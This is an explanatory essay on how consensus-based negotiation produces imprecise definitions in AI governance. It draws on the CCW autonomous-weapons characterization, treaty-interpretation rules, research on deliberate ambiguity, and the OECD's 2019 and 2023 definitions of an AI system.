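# How diplomatic consensus-drafting shapes technical definitions in AI governance

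## Definitions in law and drafting by consensus

Laws and international agreements on artificial intelligence usually begin by defining what they govern, such as an "AI system" or a "lethal autonomous weapon system". States have negotiated many of the international definitions in forums that work by consensus, meaning that they adopt a text without a vote if no participant formally objects. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a delegation that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Participants also do not have to agree on what the text means.

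In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts, a body of state delegates that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapons. Paragraph 25 of its report describes such a system as a combination of one or more weapons and technical components, "operating together", that "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly effect without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", and the Group's Chair held that the new wording means the same thing. Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He argues that engineers build a launcher as part of a missile system, whereas sensors and software on a military network can combine with a weapon loosely and change roles with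 the circumstances, so it may not be possible to list the parts of the "system" in advance. The 128 states were able to agree on the wording without choosing between these readings.

### What a scope definition decides

A scope definition determines what a legal instrument covers. No rule in the instrument applies to an object outside the definition, however dangerous the object may be, and some rules may apply to only a small part of what the definition includes. The delegates in Geneva call paragraph 25 a "characterization", meaning a provisional description that states do not yet accept as a legal definition, but it still sets the scope for the rest of their text.

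Meeting a definition is therefore separate from being restricted, and both are separate from being prohibited. The July 2026 draft placed its prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, well after the characterization. Paragraph 32 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A weapon could meet the characterization, fall outside that prohibition and remain lawful subject to conditions. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. A spam filter can be an AI system under the Act and be subject to hardly any duties, while the Act bans certain kinds of social scoring outright.

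States still fight hard over the opening definition because every later rule depends on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterization "essential" and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. A narrow characterization can exclude software that suggests targets to a commander, who then orders the strike. Israel has reportedly used such decision-support systems in Gaza, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the characterization in an earlier draft would not cover them. Tighter prohibitions in that draft would therefore not have applied to these systems.

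### How a consensus text comes about

Negotiators begin from a mandate, in which states decide what a group will produce and how it will make decisions. In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that states could accept whether or not they wanted a treaty. An earlier mandate, in GGE on LAWS (2022), required the Group to work and to adopt its report by consensus. Consensus was a choice, since under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) an international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority picks another rule. A mandate can also fix vocabulary early. In the last week of talks, South Korea defended the word "lethal" partly because it was in the mandate.

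The next step is a chair's draft. In 2024 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, proposed a "rolling text", a working draft that he revised after each round of comments. By his own account, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he compiled it from states' proposals, and it guided the talks for two and a half years. Drafting the text gives the chair some power, because delegations react more to the chair's wording than to one another's. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of 3 September 2026, shows the Chair using that power to remove a disputed paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because that is treaty language, and "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but continued with the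 talks.

Square brackets in a draft mark words that still lack agreement, sometimes with rival versions side by side. The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) opens its characterization with a bracketed clause that would tie it to "the scope of the application of the CCW". Chairs tend to take the hardest brackets into informal consultations, away from the formal record. Some of these consultations are fairly open. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes an online meeting in January 2026 for observers, including civil society groups and states outside the Convention. Others are evening sessions at the end of the week. On 3 September the Chair sent paragraphs 34 to 37 to an evening session and asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone in the meantime because he was still thinking about it.

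He treated the four paragraphs as a package. In a package deal, a delegation gives way on one point because it gains on another, so a definition can end up with words that few would have chosen on their merits. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could put the whole package in jeopardy. Such bargains depend on a rule near the start of the December draft: "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This rule makes concessions safer, since a state can withdraw one if it dislikes the rest of the text, but it also leaves every settled phrase open to change until the end. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text three years in the making.

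Adoption was brief. On the last evening the Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting's final day continue past its end, and asked delegations to return at half past seven. The official date of adoption is Friday 4 September, though an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates the agreement to Saturday. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey announced shortly before the break that it would join consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. It added that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and no other delegation replied.

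The process ends with explanatory text, which interprets a definition without being part of it. In Geneva, the Chair gave some of this explanation orally, reading out "the understandings on which the Group has proceeded". These included that "is capable of" governs everything after it and that a system's intended purpose is irrelevant. The OECD puts its explanations in a memorandum, the Council of Europe in an explanatory report, and the EU in recitals and guidelines. When drafters cannot settle a disagreement in the definition, they can often settle part of it in the explanatory text, which has a lower legal rank.

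In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, must both accept the same text, but the Council can pass most legislation by qualified majority, which requires 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A blocking minority normally needs at least four states. The difference from the CCW in Geneva is smaller in practice, because EU governments also look for broad agreement, and their ambassadors approved the AI Act unanimously in February 2024. Still, a lone objector in the Council knows that the others can go ahead without it, which they cannot do in the CCW.

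### Four kinds of imprecise wording

A vague term has clear cases but no sharp boundary. The EU definition of an AI system, which *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) reproduces in full, covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". A self-driving car clearly has autonomy and a pocket calculator does not, but the definition sets no threshold for the products in between. Learning more about a borderline product will not always settle whether it qualifies, so somebody has to decide where the threshold lies.

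An ambiguous term has more than one meaning, and each party may have a different one in mind. On 31 August 2026, delegations in Geneva discussed whether an exclusion for weapons that people send against targets they have already chosen should refer to a "specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that the first version could let a machine pick out individual targets within a broad category, while the second makes clear that a human has determined each one (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). South Korea saw no need to move the word and was content with a shared understanding of the phrase. Diplomats call such wording constructive ambiguity when they choose it on purpose so that parties who disagree can each accept it. The Chair instead tried to remove the ambiguity by keeping "specific group of targets" and putting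 on record that it means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. But the clarification is not part of the text, so a state that prefers the other reading can still point to the words.

A general term can cover many cases and still be clear. The EU definition, for example, extends to outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* points out that it therefore covers robots, video games, automated share purchases and tax systems, and calls it "future-proof" and technology-neutral. That description is easy to accept for new fields of use but less certain for new techniques, because a system must also "infer" how to generate its outputs, and what counts as inferring is open to dispute.

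Silence means that the drafters supplied no definition. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have governed "high-impact systems" but left the meaning of the phrase to later regulations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) links this gap to the bill's failure, citing legal scholars who had criticised it. The link is plausible but loose, since the bill lapsed along with everything else pending when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Unlike the other three, silence leaves the decision to whoever writes the later rules, which in Canada would have been the government.

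### How later readers interpret a treaty

Years after a negotiation, a judge or legal adviser may have to decide what a treaty term covers, using the method in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention. Under Article 31, the interpreter reads the term in good faith, giving it its ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes, any related agreement that all the parties made when concluding the treaty, and any related document that some of them made then and the others accepted. The interpreter also considers later agreements on meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant international law. A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one, and a definition clause is the clearest evidence that they did.

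Article 32 allows interpreters to use the drafting record, which lawyers call preparatory work, as a supplementary means of interpretation. They may use it to confirm a meaning they have already reached. They may use it to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN's body of legal experts, describes interpretation as "a single combined operation", so the two articles are less separate in practice than their wording suggests. The Commission also holds that both articles express customary law, so they apply even to states that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States.

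Under Article 33, each authentic language version of a treaty has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and the interpreter presumes that all versions mean the same thing. If the ordinary methods of interpretation don't resolve a difference between them, the interpreter adopts the reading that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. This complicates technical definitions, because translators may have to choose one meaning of an ambiguous English phrase when writing the Russian or Chinese version.

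If states copied paragraph 25 into a treaty, the Chair's statement about "is capable of" would probably count as preparatory work. It would rank higher, as part of the treaty's context, only if it expressed an agreement among all the parties, and silence from tired delegates is weak evidence of one. His remark that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function could carry more weight, because a rejected alternative helps to show what the drafters did not mean. Turkey's statement would show only Turkey's view. Delegations know that they are writing for later readers, and Turkey asked for its statement to be included in the meeting's record and posted on the Convention's website.

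The negotiating record is least useful where the ambiguity was deliberate, because an accurate record contains both readings. Adoption by consensus does not resolve the ambiguity. When parties to a treaty later make a decision about its meaning, the International Law Commission accepts that decision as an agreement on interpretation only so far as it expresses "agreement in substance", whatever the procedure. Later agreements and practice can also help establish whether the parties meant a term's meaning to change over time, which matters for words such as "autonomy".

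Many AI texts are not treaties, so the Vienna rules do not govern them directly. These texts include OECD recommendations, General Assembly resolutions and the September report. France pointed this out about the report during its drafting. The Court of Justice interprets EU regulations, and it too looks to wording, context and purpose.

### Three questions for the cases

To test whether a definition covered new technology without amendment, we need a technology that appeared, or became important, after the drafters had finished. We also need evidence that people applied the original wording to it. A claim on the day of adoption that the definition will last is a forecast, so it can't settle the question.

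A court, a regulator or a conference of the parties with authority over contested cases can make a vague term workable by ruling on borderline cases one at a time. Where no such body exists, each state applies its own reading, and two states can both claim to comply while doing opposite things.

It is hardest to establish whether the wording let anyone escape a duty, because governments and companies seldom announce that they have used a loophole, and an exemption that the drafters wrote on purpose is not one. There must also be a duty to escape, and paragraph 25 has none of its own so far. Diplomats at the CCW's conference in November 2026 could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this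 outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

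## Why negotiators choose imprecise words

The delegations in Geneva adopted the words "operating together" to leave open which components belong to a weapon "system". Negotiators on trade, water and war also choose imprecise words, and economists, lawyers and political scientists were studying the drawbacks well before states began to define AI. Most of their findings concern duties, such as how much water one state must deliver to another, and apply only partly to definitions.

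### Deciding now or deciding later

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ largely in when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what the duty required of a particular driver. Rules are harder to write because the drafters have to work out the answers in advance, while standards are harder to use because drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court has to work out an answer for each case. A rule therefore tends to be worth the extra drafting if the same question will come up often.

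In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how detailed a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A single speed limit is a rule with almost no detail, while a court applying a "reasonable speed" standard may consider the weather, the traffic and the state of the brakes. An AI law that covers every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power also uses a simple rule. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU definition works more like a standard because it sets no threshold.

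Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise definition takes 100 units of effort to negotiate and 1 unit for each disputed case, while a vague one takes 20 units to negotiate and 5 per case. The vague text saves 80 units at the start but loses 4 on every dispute, so the two break even at 20 cases, when each has taken 120 units. If a new technology then makes the precise text obsolete and states have to negotiate it again for another 100 units, the break-even point moves to 45 cases. Every further renegotiation adds 25 cases.

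Illustration: total cost in invented units

| Disputed cases | Precise text, never renegotiated | Precise text, renegotiated once | Vague text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 210 | 70 |
| 20 | 120 | 220 | 120 |
| 45 | 145 | 245 | 245 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 520 |

Even when technology changes often, precise text requires fewer resources than vague text over a long period if more than about 25 disputes arise for each renegotiation. A market regulator classifying thousands of products could quickly exceed that number, while a weapons treaty might see only a handful of open disputes in a decade.

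Total costs also don't show who bears them. Delegations bear the cost of negotiating, while courts, companies and later governments bear the cost of disputes, so a delegation may prefer vague text even when it is more expensive overall. In a forum that works by consensus, delegations may be unable to agree on a precise text. In that case, the realistic alternative to a vague definition is no agreement.

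### What negotiators gain

Leaving a question open can let negotiators agree on the rest of a treaty. After Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976, developed countries wanted a convention against hostage-taking, while developing countries worried that it would permit foreign military rescues. As a compromise, the 1979 convention reaffirmed the principles of the UN Charter and neither granted nor denied a right to use force in another country to rescue hostages (Byers, 2004, *Agreeing to Disagree*).

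Sometimes the imprecision comes from differences between the language versions of a text. After the Six-Day War of 1967, the Security Council called in English for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which arguably does not mean all of them. The French version refers to *the* occupied territories. Byers quotes a French diplomat's account that some delegates would accept only the English version and others only the French, so adoption depended on the mismatch.

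Governments also have to defend an agreement at home. When Jordan and Israel negotiated their 1994 peace treaty, Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel preferred fixed quantities because it expected long disagreements over any formula for dividing the water by geography, past use and need. They settled on "rightful allocation". *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* (Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein) explains that the phrase gave Jordan a reference to rights and gave Israel amounts that depended only on what the treaty specified. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) found that some of the treaty's ambiguities helped to defuse domestic opposition, while others left room to adjust the water shares in a crisis without renegotiating.

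Imprecise wording may also widen membership, since a state whose practice falls short of a strict text can still accept a loose one. For AI, the most important argument is that loose wording leaves room for technology that nobody foresaw. Canfil (2021), in *Convergent Flexibility*, tested this in an experiment with 450 law students and lawyers recruited through American law schools. Each wrote a legal opinion on a new satellite under a fictional treaty that limits how many "restricted" satellites a country may have. Canfil randomly varied whether the satellite had an ordinary orbit or an unfamiliar one that never quite repeats, and whether the treaty defined restricted satellites in specific or imprecise terms. He also varied whether the client was a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite. He offered prizes worth about $25,000 in total for persuasive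 writing.

Participants who had the specific definition readily restricted the ordinary satellite but were reluctant to restrict the unfamiliar one. With the imprecise definition, participants tended to restrict both. Those working for the interested government reached much the same conclusions, but they argued more from the government's reputation and less from the plain meaning of the text.

Canfil attributes the result to general words, which he thinks lead interpreters to agree, whereas vague words lead them to disagree by making rival readings equally plausible. The experiment supports his claim about general words better than his claim about vague ones. The imprecise treaty mixed two general provisions with two vague ones, so no participant had to interpret a definition that was only vague. The participants were also giving advice in a contest, and a government with a valuable satellite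 might ignore such advice.

### Who decides what the words mean

The harm done by leaving a question open depends on who gets to answer it. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000) compare international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far a text legally binds the states that accept it. Precision is how clearly its rules state what they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules. Their own scheme also has unclear boundaries, and they concede that "[a]ny definition is ultimately arbitrary at the margins".

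An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The EU's AI Act is high on obligation and delegation even where its definition is imprecise, because courts can rule on borderline products. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report is also imprecise, but it is low on obligation and delegation.

Security Council Resolution 1441 imposed strong legal obligations, but there was no court to interpret them. The Council adopted it unanimously on 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament duties, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Four months later the United States and Britain invaded Iraq and claimed that the Council had authorised the invasion, which France and Russia disputed.

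Both sides could argue from the text of Resolution 1441. Britain reasoned that a 1990 resolution had authorised force against Iraq, that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authority, and that a material breach revived it. Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and "consider" the situation after a further breach, but it did not require a new decision, as several members had wanted. Opponents replied that the ceasefire had ended the old authority. They noted that the resolution attached no legal consequence to the breach and lacked the phrase "use all necessary means", with which the Council traditionally authorises force. American and British representatives had also publicly confirmed that it contained no "automaticity", meaning no automatic trigger for force.

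Byers concludes that the Council's members knew the wording would support both arguments and accepted it anyway. He cites press reports that the French ambassador in Washington urged American officials to drop a second resolution and rely on their own reading of the one they had. The ambassador reportedly warned that if they tried for a second resolution and failed, nobody could doubt that the war was illegal.

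Byers also thinks the war's opponents had something to gain from the ambiguous resolution. It postponed the war and gave the United States an alternative to justifying the invasion by a broad new right of pre-emptive self-defence, which could have damaged the general rules on the use of force. He calls this use of ambiguity a "legal safety valve", and in *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021) he rejects the view that it is a design weakness. The resolution's text plainly allows both readings, but Byers partly inferred the motives.

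The compromise left the dispute unresolved, and the states with the military power to act on their reading did so. Byers observes that the more ambiguous a rule is, the more power and influence can affect its application. In May 2003, Council members worded a later resolution on Iraq very tightly so that it gave little support to claims that they had retroactively approved the war.

A powerful state can also gain its advantage earlier, while the parties are choosing the words. In the Middle Eastern water talks, Fischhendler and colleagues found that Jordan and the Palestinians asked for the terms of international water law, including joint management of the whole river basin. Israel, the strongest party, looked for substitutes that preserved the existing division of water. Its 1995 interim agreement with the Palestinians described their share as a right based on unspecified "reasonable and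 equitable" criteria. Each side could assume its own language dominated the agreement. The Palestinians later said they must not repeat such mistakes, and a draft from the Camp David talks in 2000 contained more explicit legal terms.

Postponing a dispute can also make it harder to resolve. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, followed the Israeli-Jordanian agreement into its implementation. When politics and water supplies were unstable, the parties saw any attempt to clarify the text as being about much more than sharing water, and clarifying it became much harder. Past a certain threshold, a disagreement could escalate into conflict very quickly. In the illustration above, each dispute under the vague text would then take more than 5 units. If each took 20, the precise text would take fewer units in total from the fifth dispute on, provided nobody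 had to renegotiate it.

The same treaty also provides some evidence for ambiguity. Israel and Jordan set up a Joint Water Committee, with three members from each government, to oversee implementation and deal with later problems. Harvard's Program on Negotiation credits this cooperation, which includes joint fact-finding and monitoring, with sustaining the agreement through droughts and political conflict. Ambiguity may be easier to manage when the parties have a regular forum for discussing it, though one treaty is not enough to establish that.

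### Evidence from the Paris Principles

Case studies like these cannot measure how much the wording matters. States often save firm language for promises they expect to keep easily, so good compliance with firm provisions may show only that the promises were easy. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) looked for an agreement whose drafters had little chance to match the wording to how hard each promise was to keep.

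The Paris Principles advise countries on how to design a national human rights institution, an independent public agency that promotes human rights and often hears complaints. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in October 1991, and only a few represented governments. Four participants, from the institutions of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged two years later, without a vote. The text uses weak wording for some features typical of Latin American ombudsmen and omits others, largely because the participants knew little about them.

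Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had when they were founded. The Principles recommend eight of these firmly, in precise and unconditional terms, usually with the word "shall". They recommend nine flexibly, usually with "may", and omit the other five, among them protection against dismissal without cause. Another legal scholar, who independently classified the safeguards, agreed on 21 of the 22. Before the Paris meeting, institutions had on average 63 per cent of the safeguards later recommended firmly and 64 per cent of those later recommended flexibly. The two groups were also similarly controversial at the meeting.

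Linos and Pegram estimated how the wording affected the chance that a country would adopt a safeguard for an institution founded after Paris. They adjusted for how common and controversial the safeguard had been and for country features such as wealth and level of democracy. Safeguards that the Principles omitted had a 55 per cent chance of adoption, against 74 per cent for those firmly recommended. Safeguards recommended flexibly were no more likely to be adopted than those omitted. Firm wording had the largest effect in authoritarian states, where the chance rose from 42 to 81 per cent, compared with 60 to 73 per cent in democracies.

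A comparison with institutions founded before the Paris Principles suggests that flexible wording may even have done harm. Among authoritarian states, the chance of adopting a flexibly recommended safeguard fell from 64 to 44 per cent, while the chance of adopting a firmly recommended one rose from 65 to 81 per cent. In democracies, the chance of adopting a flexibly recommended safeguard hardly changed. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments put their effort into the firm recommendations and cut back on the flexible ones, while still claiming to follow the Principles.

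Politicians in Chile used the wording this way, although the country was by then a democracy. In 2009, Chile created a national human rights institution that could not hear individual complaints, though a UN representative said every other such institution in Latin America could. A government minister defended the omission by saying that the Paris Principles did not require this power. Some human rights advocates ended up arguing against applying the Principles strictly because the regional model offered more.

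The findings come from one non-binding agreement with an unusual history, and only from countries that chose to set up an institution. The comparison over time is between different countries, and the main estimate for authoritarian states after Paris rests on 21 of them. The wording varies across only 22 safeguards, however many countries adopt them, so a few unusual safeguards could strongly affect the results, although the pattern held when Linos and Pegram excluded outliers. Experts later rated the firmly recommended safeguards as somewhat more important than the flexible ones, at 4.5 against 4.0 on a five-point scale. The main estimates adjust for these ratings, but the Principles may have influenced them. The study measures how governments designed the institutions, and a well-designed institution may still achieve little.

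Firm wording may have worked partly because a network of human rights institutions checked whether its members followed it. The network gave an "A" grade to members that had all the firmly recommended safeguards, and Linos and Pegram suspect that the grades helped these safeguards spread. The grades brought status and speaking rights in some UN bodies but no known loans or aid.

They found less support for the idea that flexible wording attracts more members. Most of the dozen countries that unexpectedly lacked an active institution had obstacles such as civil war or brutal dictatorship, which different wording would not have removed. They found tentative evidence that looser terms might have brought in Pakistan, Iran and China sooner. For a treaty on AI or weapons, China's membership alone could justify a large concession.

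### From duties to definitions

These results do not apply directly to definitions, because nobody complies with or breaches a definition. Much of the flexibility that Linos and Pegram measured was the difference between "may" and "shall", words that definitions usually do not contain, so their study is better evidence about optional duties than about vague nouns. The strategic behaviour they describe applies to definitions more easily. A company or government that wants to avoid a duty can claim that a vague definition does not cover its system, or redesign the system to fall just outside a precise one.

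An imprecise definition can also make the duties that depend on it imprecise. Linos and Pegram contrast a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical with a duty to destroy "substantial quantities" of it. Specifying 1,000 tons makes compliance easier to check, but only if the parties agree on which chemicals count as dangerous. Each duty that uses the term creates more possible disputes about its meaning, which, on Kaplow's reasoning, is a reason to settle that meaning early. Rapid technological change is a reason to keep the definition somewhat flexible, and Canfil's results suggest that drafters should do so by using a broad category whose members are easy to recognise.

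These drawbacks also depend on where the definition appears. In a non-binding recommendation, a vague definition is easy to agree on and causes few disputes. If legislators later copy it into a binding law, the disputes multiply, even though negotiators chose the wording when little depended on it.

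## The OECD definition and the boundary it leaves open

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both took their definition of an AI system from an OECD recommendation that is not legally binding. The OECD has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, and its recommendations need the agreement of every member that does not abstain. Governments outside the organisation can also adhere to a recommendation, and the OECD (2024) counted eight that had adhered to this one, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

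### From a textbook to a recommendation

According to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisation's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form a group of experts to propose principles for AI. The group included more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD list of participants includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which are not members of the organisation.

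In November 2018 the experts set up a subgroup to describe an AI system, with the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik as one of its moderators. They wanted wording that was understandable, technically accurate, technology-neutral and usable in the short and long term. The OECD's *The technical landscape* traces their approach to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In this approach, an AI system has sensors that collect data from an environment, an "operational logic" that turns the data into predictions, recommendations or decisions, and actuators that change the environment. In a self-driving car, cameras supply the data and the brakes carry out a decision to stop. People can also act as sensors or actuators, such as a bank employee who refuses a loan because of a computer's credit score.

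This approach meant the experts did not have to define intelligence. The OECD's later blog post *What is AI?* explains that the organisation chose from the outset to define an "AI system" because that is more tangible than "AI" and easier to use in policy. People who disagree about whether a chess program is intelligent can still agree on its inputs and outputs. This creates a problem, however, because very simple machines also have inputs and outputs.

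The experts' description of February 2019 had three sentences. The first described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives" and so influences real or virtual environments. The second described how the system perceives its environment, turns these perceptions into a model and uses "model inference" to formulate options. The third added that AI systems have varying levels of autonomy. The definition that the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019 kept the first and third but dropped the second. It therefore listed what an AI system produces but set no condition on how.

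Keeping the middle sentence would not have narrowed the definition much. The experts accepted models that people build by hand from their own knowledge, and one of their examples of a model was a set of fixed rules that always leads to a single recommendation.

### The revision of 2023

The revision went through the Working Party on AI Governance, a body of national delegates that the OECD created in 2022. It met in November 2022 and in April and July 2023. On 16 October 2023 it held a joint session with its parent, the Digital Policy Committee, which approved a new definition. The OECD Council adopted the definition on 8 November.

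The main changes to the definition

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Method | no condition | the system "infers", from its input, how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Variation between systems | autonomy | autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" |

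The delegates removed "human-defined" and added "explicit or implicit", so the definition covers systems whose objectives are not written in their code. The developer of a game-playing program usually codes its objective directly. A developer who trains a language model to predict the next word gets a system that imitates human writing, and may not know which objectives it has picked up from the data. The new wording also covers a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights, because the rule's purpose, such as avoiding accidents, is not written in the program.

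The deletion could have caused a diplomatic problem, since readers might conclude that nobody is responsible for goals a machine has formed by itself. The OECD addressed this in an explanatory memorandum, where it says that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, and that humans are ultimately responsible for harm. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI terminology, still refers to "human-defined objectives".

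Adding "content" made clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI, which produces text, images and video. In a late 2023 commentary, Karathanasis quotes Russell, the textbook's co-author, explaining that content is technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions. On that view, the word reassured readers without extending the definition. The ISO standard already listed content among the outputs of an AI system.

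The OECD says it replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity and to align with other international processes. One of those processes was the AI Act, then in its final months of negotiation. The change made the contrast with "virtual" clearer, but it may have excluded social and mental environments, which the experts had counted as real in 2019. One of their examples was a credit-scoring system that influences whether people get loans, and a loan refusal is not obviously a change in a physical or virtual environment. Someone reading the definition literally could try to argue that it doesn't cover credit scoring, though nobody seems to have done so.

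"Adaptiveness" refers to systems that continue to change after their release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. The OECD also wanted to correct a misreading of the old phrase "varying levels" of autonomy, which could suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time. The drafters meant that systems differ from one another. The new sentence excludes no systems, because it is only an observation that AI systems vary. But it does point regulators to a difficulty described in the OECD's memorandum. Tests at the time of release may no longer hold once a system has adapted, and assuring every possible future version is much harder than assuring a system that stays the same.

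### Two meanings of "infers"

"Infers" is the only new word that might separate AI from ordinary software. Engineers usually use "inference" to mean a finished system generating an output from an input, as when a chatbot answers a prompt. The OECD's memorandum keeps this meaning but also applies the term to the "build phase", in which developers or their software derive a model from data and other inputs. A system can therefore satisfy one meaning of the word without the other.

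For a neural network that recognises faces, the inference happens while the network is being built, when software works out from example images how to tell faces apart. Engineers gave Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, the rules of the game, and most of its good moves came from reasoning about future positions during play. By accepting both meanings of "infer", the OECD could include machine learning as well as the older, logic-based kind of AI. Its drafters used ambiguity more openly than the Security Council did in its wording on Iraq, because they stated both readings and combined them.

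Accepting both senses also sets a low threshold. ISO/IEC 22989 defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises, and a premise can be a rule or a piece of raw data. Applying one fixed rule to one measurement might therefore count as inference. The building sense is no easier to limit. The OECD counts rules and code that people write during development as "input", and its account of the build phase leaves open whether the software or a person has to derive the model. If a person can derive it, much conventional programming qualifies.

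The OECD's *What is AI?* describes "no clear red line but a continuum" between AI and other software. Its example is software that reads printed text, which the public once regarded as AI and mostly no longer does, although the methods are textbook AI. The memorandum leaves users to judge what falls within its scope. The OECD accepts that they may need further criteria to narrow the definition in a specific context, but it does not supply them.

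This guidance also has a lower status than the definition. The member states adopted the new wording, including the word "infers", in the Council, the OECD's highest decision-making body. The Digital Policy Committee approved the memorandum explaining that word five weeks later, on 15 December 2023, and did not submit it to the Council for adoption. The OECD (2024) published the memorandum on 5 March 2024.

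### A thermostat, a decision tree and a language model

An ordinary thermostat is hard to exclude under the 2019 wording. It is a machine with a human-defined objective, say 20 degrees, and it decides when to switch on the heating, which changes a real environment. The 2023 wording adds that the system must infer how to generate its output. A thermostat does not infer in the building sense, because an engineer fixed its rule in advance. It arguably does infer in the running sense, since it produces an output from an input. The rule "heat the room when it is colder than 20 degrees" has the same form as the OECD's example of stopping at a red light. Most people would still exclude the thermostat, but more on common sense than on the text. A thermostat that learns from past use when a household is at home is a much clearer case of an AI system.

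A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions. Suppose a bank's software derives one from old repayment records, and the tree refuses a loan if the applicant has missed two payments and earns less than €20,000. The OECD listed decision trees among machine-learning techniques in 2019, so this program is an AI system. Now suppose an experienced loan officer at another bank writes a program with the same questions and thresholds. The two programs give every applicant the same answer, but the second did not infer anything while the officer was building it, and whether it infers anything when it runs is as doubtful as it is for the thermostat.

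The OECD counts hand-built systems as AI and regards the engineer as the source of part of their intelligence. However, its example is Deep Blue, whose reasoning was far more complex than two questions about a loan. A regulator who inspected the two banks' software could not tell the programs apart and would have to ask how each bank had made its program. Applicants wrongly refused a loan would suffer the same harm at either bank.

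There is little doubt that a large language model infers in both senses, since training software derives it from huge amounts of text and it then generates content from prompts. But the OECD treats a model as a component of an AI system, so a chatbot counts as an AI system and the file of numbers that makes up its model does not count on its own.

Language models also test whether the 2019 definition could cover new technology without amendment. If Russell is right that the definition already included content, it could. The OECD nevertheless amended it after four and a half years, so nobody had to rely on the old wording for long. The Council was able to adopt the change about three weeks after the committee approved it because the text is a recommendation. States often have to ratify amendments to a treaty, and can end up with different versions in force.

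### Incidents and hazards

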